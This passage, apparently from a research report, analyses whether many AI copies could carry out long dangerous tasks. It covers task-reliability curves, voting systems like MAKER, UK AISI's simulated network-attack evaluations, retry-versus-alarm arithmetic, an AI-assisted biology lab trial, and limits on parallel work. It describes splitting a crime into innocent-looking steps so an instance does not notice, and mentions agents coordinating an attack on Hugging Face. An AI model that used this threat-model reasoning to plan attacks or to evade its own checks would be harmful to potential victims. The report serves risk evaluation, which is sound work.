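where $t$ is the time a human needs and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. To be 99% reliable, it would have to stick to tasks that take a human less than a minute.

Ord found that this curve fitted about as well as METR's, which has an extra adjustable number. He took this as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing one usually means failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Humans did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

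A constant failure rate didn't fit the agents exactly either. It implies that the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. METR also read records of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than an early GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked. The newer models still struggled where they got no clear feedback.

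Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis with a more flexible curve suggested that an agent becomes less likely to fail per minute as it gets further into a task. That would help anyone planning a long operation, because an agent that got through the early steps would probably get through the later ones.

But the same curve can arise even if no agent becomes more reliable. If an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 1,000 minutes on the others, it completes 75% of 10-minute tasks and 47% of 100-minute tasks. With a single constant failure rate, completing 75% of the 10-minute tasks would imply completing only about 5% of the 100-minute tasks. The average failure rate seems to fall only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote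 to his first paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proposes a way round this problem, which is to run each task more than once. If an agent fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ on a given task, its chance of completing the task in two separate runs is

$$\left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^2 = e^{-\lambda(2t)},$$

which is also its chance of completing an equally difficult task of twice the length in one run. This remains true after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. If the failure rate falls during a task, double successes should be rarer than this. If it rises, they should be more common.

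In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of a falling rate for any model. For the five leading models in METR's older set of results, double successes were common enough to suggest a rising rate, as expected if mistakes pile up. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the evidence of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed on. The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a long task is like a short one continued. Long tasks may simply be harder for AI than the human times suggest.

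For a group of copies, the agreement between repeated runs matters more than the shape of the curve. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that repeated runs by one model on one task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. Copies tend to fail together here too, so 20 full attempts usually have a lower chance of success than the 50% in the table above.

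### A million steps without an error

Voting can make a long chain of steps far more reliable than the model that carries it out. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $D$ discs this takes at least $2^D-1$ moves, so 20 discs take at least 1,048,575. Leading AI models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six discs but almost always failed with more.

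The system that Meyerson and colleagues built, MAKER, gives each instance a single move to make. The instance receives the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the resulting position. Several instances answer the same question, and MAKER accepts the first answer that gets $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong votes go to one alternative, the right answer wins with probability

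$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Suppose one vote in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues measured. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the wrong answer wins about one step in a billion, and the chance of completing the puzzle is 99.9%. The lead MAKER needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the actual run, GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, made every move correctly with the same required lead.

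Voting works only if the copies don't make the same mistakes, and here they mostly didn't. In a preliminary test on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, two runs of the model never went wrong at the same step. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, since either was a sign that the copy had become confused. This greatly reduced the number of steps at which the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still took 18 rounds to settle.

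Voting after every move was also important. If each instance made many moves before a vote, two instances would rarely produce exactly the same long answer, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves between votes. Extra copies can vote at the same time, but the million moves still have to happen in order, a limit the next section discusses.

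The puzzle suits this method unusually well because people already know how to solve it. The instructions gave each instance a complete strategy, so it only had to apply a rule to the current position. Each step had one right answer, all the relevant information was visible, and the steps were much alike, so Meyerson and colleagues could measure the error rate in advance and calculate how many votes they needed. They call applying a given strategy *execution*, as opposed to the *insight* needed to find one. They acknowledge that a short computer program could also solve the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show a collective discovering anything.

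A hacker inside an unfamiliar network has no such strategy to hand out. His next move depends on what he finds on each machine, and there may be several good moves or none. Voting would also be the wrong method for steps that most copies get wrong, because it misses rare correct answers. At those steps, the collective needs a way to check the result.

Meyerson and colleagues have begun extending MAKER to less regular problems. In the more general version, some instances propose ways to split a task and others vote on the proposals. The team reports promising early results on multiplying large numbers, but leaves open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or can be split only in ways that are too hard to find.

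They also argue that this design would be safer than relying on ever more capable models, because each instance is given very little information and can do very little, which makes it easy to restrict and audit. This seems right for a company building the system for honest purposes. But the same design could help an attacker, because an instance given only one innocent-looking step may not detect that it is helping with a crime. An attacker who already has a reliable plan may also be able to carry it out with a model well below any danger threshold.

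### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on something closer to a real attack. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack requires 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, and groups the steps into nine milestones. The agent has to explore the network, steal login details, move between machines and work out how unfamiliar software functions.

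In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

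Mythos Preview's six extra steps clearly came from its being a better model rather than from more attempts, since it and Opus 4.6 each had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The newer version's improvement from three completed runs to six is less certain, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. However, the newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

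More attempts help a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the first version of Mythos Preview had a 30% chance per run, five runs would give an 83% chance of at least one complete attack, and ten would give 97%. Opus 4.6's ten failures don't show whether more attempts would have helped. Its chance per run could have been zero, or it could have been as high as 26%, in which case a few dozen copies would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

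Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps over its ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the other seven averaged about 18 steps each, which gives a rough idea of where they failed. An agent could retry a step until it ran out of tokens, so a single mistake did not end a run. AISI found that models were still making progress as they approached the token limit, so longer runs would probably have got further. Extra tokens allow both more careful thinking and more tries, and AISI's results don't separate the two effects.

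They also don't show what a collective could do, because the runs were independent. Copies that shared their progress, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, might have got further. A useful experiment would be to give ten copies of Opus 4.6 a shared record of their progress and the same total number of tokens, then test whether they could complete the attack together.

Performance on single tasks is a poor guide to performance on the whole chain. AISI also has a set of self-contained hacking tasks, six of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a much smaller token budget, but its newer version still failed 4 of 10 runs on The Last Ones. Failing the chain could also make a model seem less dangerous than it is, because it might be missing only one skill, which a human accomplice or another model could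 supply.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend. On Ord's original assumption of a constant failure rate, each doubling replaces a model's chance of success with its square root. If a model had a 3.4% chance of completing a long attack, its successor would have a 19% chance after one doubling and a 43% chance after two. The older model would need about 16 independent full attempts to match that 43%, so a large group of copies might be only some months ahead of a single instance of a later model.

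By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the full simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*. Models whose weights anyone can download were about seven months behind. These models are especially relevant to collectives because their developers can't switch them off or limit how many copies people run. The Decoder adds that AISI's tests can't distinguish a model that lacks a hacking skill from one that can't keep to a plan over a long attack.

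### What an alarm does to the second try

The Last Ones makes it easy for an agent to try again after a failed step, because nobody is defending the network and setting off an alert has no consequences. The agent also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore says only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, and that it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July, AISI still described its simulated networks as lacking these defences.

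The alarm calculation in the previous section covered only getting in, but it extends to the whole chain. Suppose each failed try ends the whole attack with probability $d$, and otherwise the copies may try the step again as often as they like. They get past one step with probability $p/(p+(1-p)d)$, so their chance of completing all $k$ steps is

$$P = \left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)d}\right)^k.$$

For 32 steps with a 90% chance each, this gives:

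| Chance that a failed try ends the attack | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 97% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 3.4% |

If an alarm catches every failure, the copies can't retry, and their chance of success is 3.4%, the same as for a single attempt. An alarm that catches only half of the failures still stops most attacks. Extra copies don't raise the chance of success in either case, and may lower it if several fail at once.

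Attackers can partly get around this by practising some steps on their own copy of the software, or by moving to another organisation after an alarm. Even if every alarm were perfect, targeting twenty organisations would give them about a 50% chance of completing at least one attack, assuming the attempts are independent and the defenders don't warn one another. That might be enough for criminals who want money from anybody, but trying other organisations doesn't help somebody who wants to shut down one particular power grid.

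A better model depends less on retrying. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it completes the 32-step attack 72% of the time, even if any failure ends the attack. The advantage of a single more capable system over many weaker copies should therefore be greatest against well-defended targets, which AISI's published tests don't yet include.

### Biological weapons and work in the laboratory

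Making and using a biological weapon is also a weak-link task, and much of it is physical. People have to obtain materials, keep living organisms alive and uncontaminated, and avoid infecting themselves or attracting attention. Written instructions can't teach all of this, because laboratory workers learn much of their skill by practising and watching others.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had money, trained scientists and laboratories in the early 1990s. It tried several times to attack people with biological agents, but nobody is known to have died. In 1993, its members sprayed bacteria from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but the strain was generally harmless to people. When the group released nerve gas, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, it killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, even though the gas was impure and the members spread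 it crudely.

Aum's biological programme could try again after a failure, but it had very little ability to check its work. A release that harms nobody doesn't show which of many steps went wrong, so repeating it may just repeat the mistake. Advice from a capable AI model might have helped the group find some of its errors, which is a large part of the worry about such models today. But the failures of one group three decades ago don't prove that the need for laboratory skill would stop a better organised one.

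*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment on whether AI can supply some of that skill. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned about half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet without AI. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence. The AI companies' usual safety filters were off, and participants could try each task as often as time allowed.

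Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the people without AI to succeed, and 40% of those with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from AI in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one.

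AI appeared more helpful when Hong and colleagues measured partial progress. They divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and 21 of those stages were each reached by a larger share of the people with AI than of those without it. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

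In Kremer's model, gains at separate steps multiply, so a 1.4-fold improvement at each of three independent steps would make the whole sequence 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The smaller gain makes sense if the same skilful people tend to succeed at every step, because improving their chances at one step then adds less to the total.

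The weakest step also limited what AI help could achieve. AI seemed to help most with growing cells. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at this, compared with 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days earlier on average. But most of the people who grew cells still failed to complete the sequence. If AI had let everyone grow cells and changed nothing else, the completion rate would have risen from 5.2% to perhaps 7.6%.

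Within the AI group, people who used more tokens per session were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for the comparison. This is weak evidence that using AI more doesn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help. But it fits both groups' reports that YouTube videos were more useful than any single AI model. A person who could consult a thousand instances would still have to do the lab work by hand, and might not know which question to ask or which answer to trust.

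More instances could also help by checking one another's advice before anybody acted on it. This might have helped in the trial, where the models often gave wrong recommendations for one of the core tasks, although copies would repeat any error they shared. Instances could also advise many groups at once. If each group had a small, independent chance of success, more groups would make at least one success more likely, but the number of people willing and able to try would limit how many groups there could be.

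Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Newer models make fewer mistakes in biology, people are getting better at using them, and AI connected to automated laboratory equipment would depend less on a novice's manual skill. Trained biologists might also benefit more than novices, since they can recognise a bad answer. On the other hand, the trial was easier than a real attempt because it left out steps that a secret group would have to complete. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain the materials, and practised the tasks separately rather than combining them into one project.

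### Known weapons and novel ones

Anthropic divides the chemical and biological risks of its models into two categories, known weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). For a known weapon, someone has already shown that a complete chain of steps exists, so AI adds danger mainly by raising the chance of success at each step for people who would otherwise fail. Trials like Hong and colleagues' measure that fairly directly. To account for many AI copies, an evaluator should ask which steps the copies can retry on a computer and which still require a person in a laboratory.

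A novel weapon needs an additional step, because somebody has to invent it. A later section, on insight, discusses whether many copies can invent something that no single copy could. The inventor would then still have to complete the physical work, with no earlier success to follow and less idea of what a correct result looks like at each stage. A model that can't invent a new weapon may still be very useful to somebody making an old one, so passing a test for CB-2 wouldn't show that a model is safe under CB-1.

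## Steps that must wait for one another, and the cost of handing work over

Retries and votes make a long chain of steps more reliable, but not faster. MAKER still had to make its million or so moves in the Towers of Hanoi one after another. At one second a move, that takes about 12 days, however many instances vote on each move.

A delay like this protects people only if the attacker has a deadline. A criminal who can wait 12 days loses little. But if a software company is 10 days from repairing the flaw he needs, he will be too late, and extra copies won't help him. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much extra copies can shorten a dangerous task, as well as whether they can complete it.

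### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out the basic limit in 1967. Let one worker need one unit of time for a whole task, and let $s$ be the share of that time that goes on work nobody can divide. When $N$ workers join in, this share still takes $s$. The rest takes $(1-s)/N$ if they split it perfectly. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up:

$$S = \frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{N}}.$$

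| Indivisible share of the work | 10 workers | 1,000 workers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.98 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

If only 5% of the work cannot be divided, a thousand workers finish 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish more than 20 times as fast. The first hundred workers already give a speed-up of 16.8, so each of the other 900 adds very little.

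In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) adapt the law to teams of AI agents, but they call this version a back-of-envelope heuristic that still needs testing. The original law is simple arithmetic, and it is optimistic because it assumes that workers lose no time coordinating.

Extra copies can't shorten the part of a task that can't be divided, but making each instance faster can. That is why Bostrom thought speed superintelligence was best suited to long series of steps. Even a very fast instance, though, has to wait for a person to answer an email or for an experiment to finish. A later section discusses this delay in AI research.

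Amdahl's law also assumes a task of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger problems, in which the share of work that can't be split is often smaller. Attackers who don't mind whom they hit could likewise use more instances to attack more targets. If an attack on one company takes a 20-hour chain of steps, a thousand instances can attack a thousand companies in those 20 hours, though they can't finish any one attack sooner.

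### The critical path

In most projects, some steps must wait for others, while unrelated steps can go on at the same time. The *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the shortest time the project can take.

A report might need two hours of collecting data, one hour of cleaning it, three separate analyses of two, three and four hours, and two hours of writing up. The work adds up to 14 hours. The longest chain runs through the four-hour analysis and takes nine hours, so three workers can finish in nine hours and a fourth would have nothing to do. Shortening the two-hour analysis would save no time. Cutting the longest one from four hours to one would save only one hour, because the three-hour analysis would then be the longest.

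In general, let $W$ be the total work and $C$ the length of the critical path. If no worker ever stands idle while a step is ready, $N$ equally fast workers need a time $T_N$ between these limits:

$$\max\left(\frac{W}{N},\ C\right) \le T_N \le \frac{W}{N} + C.$$

For a very large group $W/N$ is close to zero, and the time approaches $C$.

The number of steps in an attack doesn't show the length of its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. In a network like the one AISI simulated, several agents could explore different machines at once, but they couldn't log in with a stolen password until one of them had obtained it.

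The critical path also depends on the method, so a task that looks sequential may only need a better method before many copies can share it. MAKER works out each position of the discs from the previous one, so its path is more than a million moves long. But a known rule gives any move directly from its number. The disc to move depends on how many times the move's number divides by two. Move 12 divides by two twice, so it moves the third-smallest disc, and a similar rule gives the pegs. A million instances could therefore each write down one move at the same time, and the whole list would be ready almost at once, though somebody with a real set of discs would still have to move them in order.

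### Problems that may have no shortcut

Computer scientists have tried to identify problems for which no such method exists. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Some of these problems, such as adding up a long list of numbers, divide extremely well among processors. Formally, a problem divides well if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of $\log n$ when the number of processors can grow as a fixed power of $n$.

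A problem is *P-complete* if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by a fast parallel procedure. An efficient parallel method for one P-complete problem would therefore provide one for every problem in P. Nobody has found such a method in decades of work, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved this.

A system called Rule 110 is a simple example. It starts with a row of black and white cells, and eight rules determine the colour of each cell in the next row from the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. No known general method can predict the colour of a cell many rows later while skipping most of the rows in between.

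Extra workers can still speed up such a problem. If each row has a million cells, a million workers can take one cell each and complete a row in one round. They have to do the rows in order, but they finish about a million times sooner than one worker would. If the conjecture is right, P-completeness rules out only the more extreme speed-up of skipping nearly all the rows.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply these ideas to AI. They claim that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, requires more computing steps in sequence, not just more parallel computing. They compare a pile of easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be the same, but many blanks in the easy puzzles can be filled in independently, while each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others.

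Their argument starts with a single model. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it performs a fixed number of steps in sequence, however wide the layers are. When the model writes out its reasoning, each word becomes input for the next pass, so the chain of steps can grow much longer. Liu and colleagues also prove that diffusion models, which refine an answer over many rounds, have the same limit if each round uses a network of fixed depth.

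If a thousand copies of an AI each write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, they produce ten million tokens between them, but the longest chain is still 10,000. Working separately, they could not solve a problem that needs a chain of a million dependent tokens. One copy that could run long enough might solve it, and so might a series of copies, if each could continue where the last one stopped.

Liu and colleagues assume the conjecture about P without proving it, and they acknowledge that their argument concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Most cases in practice may divide well, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For problems harder than P, the main obstacle is the amount of computing rather than the order of the steps.

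P-completeness does not imply that cyberattacks or weapons design must be sequential, because it describes how a family of problems behaves as the problems get larger, and an attacker has a single problem of a fixed size. To find out how much of a particular attack must be done in sequence, somebody would have to work out its critical path and then check whether a different method had a shorter one.

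### What gets lost when work changes hands

A single instance can't continue a chain of reasoning forever, because it can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. When it reaches that limit, a successor has to work from a summary or notes. Notes usually record the conclusions but leave out many of the dead ends, half-formed suspicions and reasons for rejecting ideas.

Catching up takes time as well. If each worker has a turn of length $t$ and needs $h$ of it to understand what the others did, a job that requires $W$ of productive work takes

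$$n = \frac{W}{t-h}$$

turns. With ten-minute turns, an hour of work takes six turns if nobody has to catch up, 12 if catching up takes five minutes, and 60 if it takes nine. If it takes all ten, the group never finishes, however many people are waiting to take over.

Ought, a research organisation, tried this with people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the motivation with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate parts of it to 100 very fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has only 15 minutes of its own time, but can delegate to 100 more. Ought wanted to know which problems such a tree of assistants could solve from small contributions when most of the contributors don't know the whole problem.

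The organisation ran its relay experiment, described in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, from September to November 2018. Volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that require both mathematics and code. The first player had ten minutes to work on a puzzle, writing notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. The next player then took over without having seen any of the earlier work. A relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle.

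The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) counts 281 separate attempts, totalling about 47 hours. In the longest relay, 41 players made a lot of progress, but one wrong line of code remained at the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. On another puzzle, the players' answer was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

One participant later recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. He could contribute much more when an earlier player had set out a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Other players began labelling their notes to show what a newcomer could skip, and some used their turns to tidy up for the next person.

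The low success rate is weak evidence against relays in general. Players spent 47 hours on 40 puzzles, an average of 70 minutes each, so many relays had no more time than one person might have needed. Some of the players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and Ought had no comparison group of people who tried to. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than ordinary work.

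In another set of trials, Ought had teams of seven to ten people break reading-comprehension questions into a tree of smaller questions. In most trials, each person had about 90 seconds per part. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the team at least one to two hours. Ought still thought its teams could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time, so the main loss seemed to be speed.

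AI instances would have some advantages in a relay. They can read ten pages in seconds, so $h$ is much smaller for them, and they don't get impatient with tidying up. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents built on one another's findings through a message board, although their coordination sometimes broke down. The line of bad code would still be a problem, because a copy with the same blind spots might well miss it too unless it ran a test that exposed the fault.

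### Dividing one job among several agents

When several agents work on parts of the same job at once, each of them has to catch up at the start, and somebody has to fit the parts together at the end. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, argue that these two costs explain why teams of AI agents are often slower than one agent. They call the first *re-exploration*, in which each worker rediscovers what the coordinator already knew, and the second *alignment*, in which someone reconciles outputs that don't match. If part $i$ takes time $\tau_i$, splitting the job saves time only when

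$$\sum_i \tau_i > \max_i \tau_i + C_{\text{exp}} + C_{\text{align}},$$

where $C_{\text{exp}}$ and $C_{\text{align}}$ are the two costs. With four parts of ten minutes each, the agents come out ahead only if they spend less than 30 minutes on catching up and reconciling.

Copies can avoid much of the first cost in a way that people can't. A system called SquidAgent starts each worker with a duplicate of the coordinator's entire conversation, including everything the coordinator has read and decided. It reduces the second cost by having the coordinator write down shared conventions, such as names and formats, before the workers separate. On nine tasks, SquidAgent finished 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

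Duplicating a conversation helps when work is split up, but not when the results have to be combined. Once the workers separate, each learns things the others don't know, which they can share only through messages and files. Nine tasks are also too few to show how well the method would work with thousands of agents or over several weeks.

### When teams of agents do worse than one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with small teams under controlled conditions in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The paper's current version covers 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six sets of tasks and five ways of organising the work. In one of the five, a single agent did everything. In the other four, team members worked independently, discussed the task as equals, followed a coordinator, or mixed coordination with discussion.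 Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could do less.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
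| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's official filings while another followed the news and a third looked at its operations. With a coordinator to combine their findings, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent tended to search sources one at a time and run out of steps before it had covered enough.

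The Minecraft tasks had little work to divide. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A coordinated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though everyone could already see the inventory. A third agent did the only necessary work. Messages between the agents used up much of the budget.

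Kim and colleagues also estimated how far mistakes spread. Compared with a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked their work. These figures come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records and measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The system joined the independent teams' outputs together without a vote or test to select good answers, so their results are a poor guide to a search in which a reliable checker picks out one success.

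The overall pattern is also less predictable than the two extremes suggest. Kim and colleagues fitted a formula to their results that explained about 37% of the variation among held-out configurations (a cross-validated $R^2$ of 0.373). A simpler formula, using only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little. The full formula did better at ranking, and picked the best arrangement in 87% of the held-out cases.

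The fixed budget is the main limitation of these results as evidence about large collectives. The number of agents ranged from one to four, and each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone. Someone with a million copies and plenty of computing power could give every copy a full budget. They could also have one copy do the sequential work while the others stayed idle, and the group would then do no worse than a single agent. The losses in Minecraft therefore show how much performance falls when agents with a tight budget split up a task poorly suited to division, but they don't establish an upper limit for a well-supplied group.

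To avoid those losses, the group has to recognise which tasks it shouldn't divide. *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, a later study by Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), suggests that it can. They built 233 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a phone across several shops, for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A planning agent assigned each task's work to up to five workers with separate desktops. When the steps depended on one another, it gave nearly all the work to one worker.

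Their system completed 46.4% of the tasks, while the best single agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.5%. It also took about half as many sequential steps and used less than half as many tokens. Agents tend to become slower and less accurate as the record of their work grows. Dividing the work keeps each record short, which may explain why the team was both faster and more reliable. But Yu and colleagues chose many of the tasks because they divide well, and the two systems differed in more than the number of agents.

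These newer systems have reduced the overhead of dividing work that could already be divided, but neither they nor SquidAgent shortened a chain of dependent steps by adding agents.

### A program translated in 11 days

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig, and in 2026 he used many instances of Claude to translate it into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation. His article is therefore a company's own account of what its product can do.

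The port covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days, using about 50 workflows, which are scripted jobs that can each direct many instances. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the main stages. Sumner divided the translation among four groups of 16 instances, which finished it in about two days. Each change had to pass two adversarial reviews. At that point none of the new program would compile, meaning that the computer couldn't yet turn it into a form it could run. Claude then worked through about 1,600 errors in about 12 hours, one part of the program at a time.

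Translation suits copies unusually well. The old program already specified what each part had to do, so the copies could work on separate files without agreeing on a design. The compiler then caught many of the mismatches between their work. Fixing these was an alignment cost in Lin and colleagues' sense, but it took little time compared with what the copies saved.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much more time extra copies could have saved. Sixty-four instances working for two days do as much as one instance working for 128 days. If the other nine days had been completely indivisible, a single instance would have needed 137 days, about 12 times as long as the port took. On the same assumption, even an unlimited number of copies could not have cut the 11 days below nine. The other stages must have included some divisible work, though, so enough copies could probably have finished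 in less than nine days.

The developers also did not make a general release as soon as they finished the translation. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, noted in July that they had changed Bun's version number to 1.4.0 on 17 May but had not yet published that version outside their test channel, though his copy of Claude Code already contained it.

### More code, but not many more releases

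Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for the same gap across ordinary software development. They combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted a new kind of tool with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of *commits*, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

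Releases of finished software rose much less. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) puts the increase at 30%. LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026), an earlier report on the same research, puts it at 20% and reports a 741% increase in code written. By either figure, most of the extra activity never reached a release.

Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people further along the chain, who still have to do their part before the software can go out. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they would be like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless without right ones, and at very high values either could do the other's job. A standard production formula with an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights is

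$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is the work AI does, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is output, all starting at 1. If $A$ rises by 180% and $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. If $A$ grows without limit, output rises by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made here for simplicity, but the result is close to what happened to releases, and on this formula almost all of the benefit has already arrived.

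The number of new apps rose moderately in four large app marketplaces, but total usage didn't rise. Users have limited time, so new apps may have competed for the same attention, as extra propaganda does. Releases are also an imperfect measure, since a developer may put more improvements into each release.

Sumner's port went much faster because Claude did most of the reviewing and repairing as well as the writing, and because Sumner already knew exactly what the finished program should do. Most developers also have to find out what their users want and get other people to approve the result. Attackers don't need customers or approval, so the small rise in releases doesn't limit how much faster they could work, but they would still have to wait for a victim to reply or a delivery to arrive.

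## Whether many lesser minds can produce a research breakthrough

Sumner's copies of Claude translated a program that already existed, so they never had to discover how it should work. In research, somebody has to find an idea that nobody has had before. If a thousand copies of a model spend a month on an open problem and make no progress, whether a million copies would do better depends on why the thousand failed.

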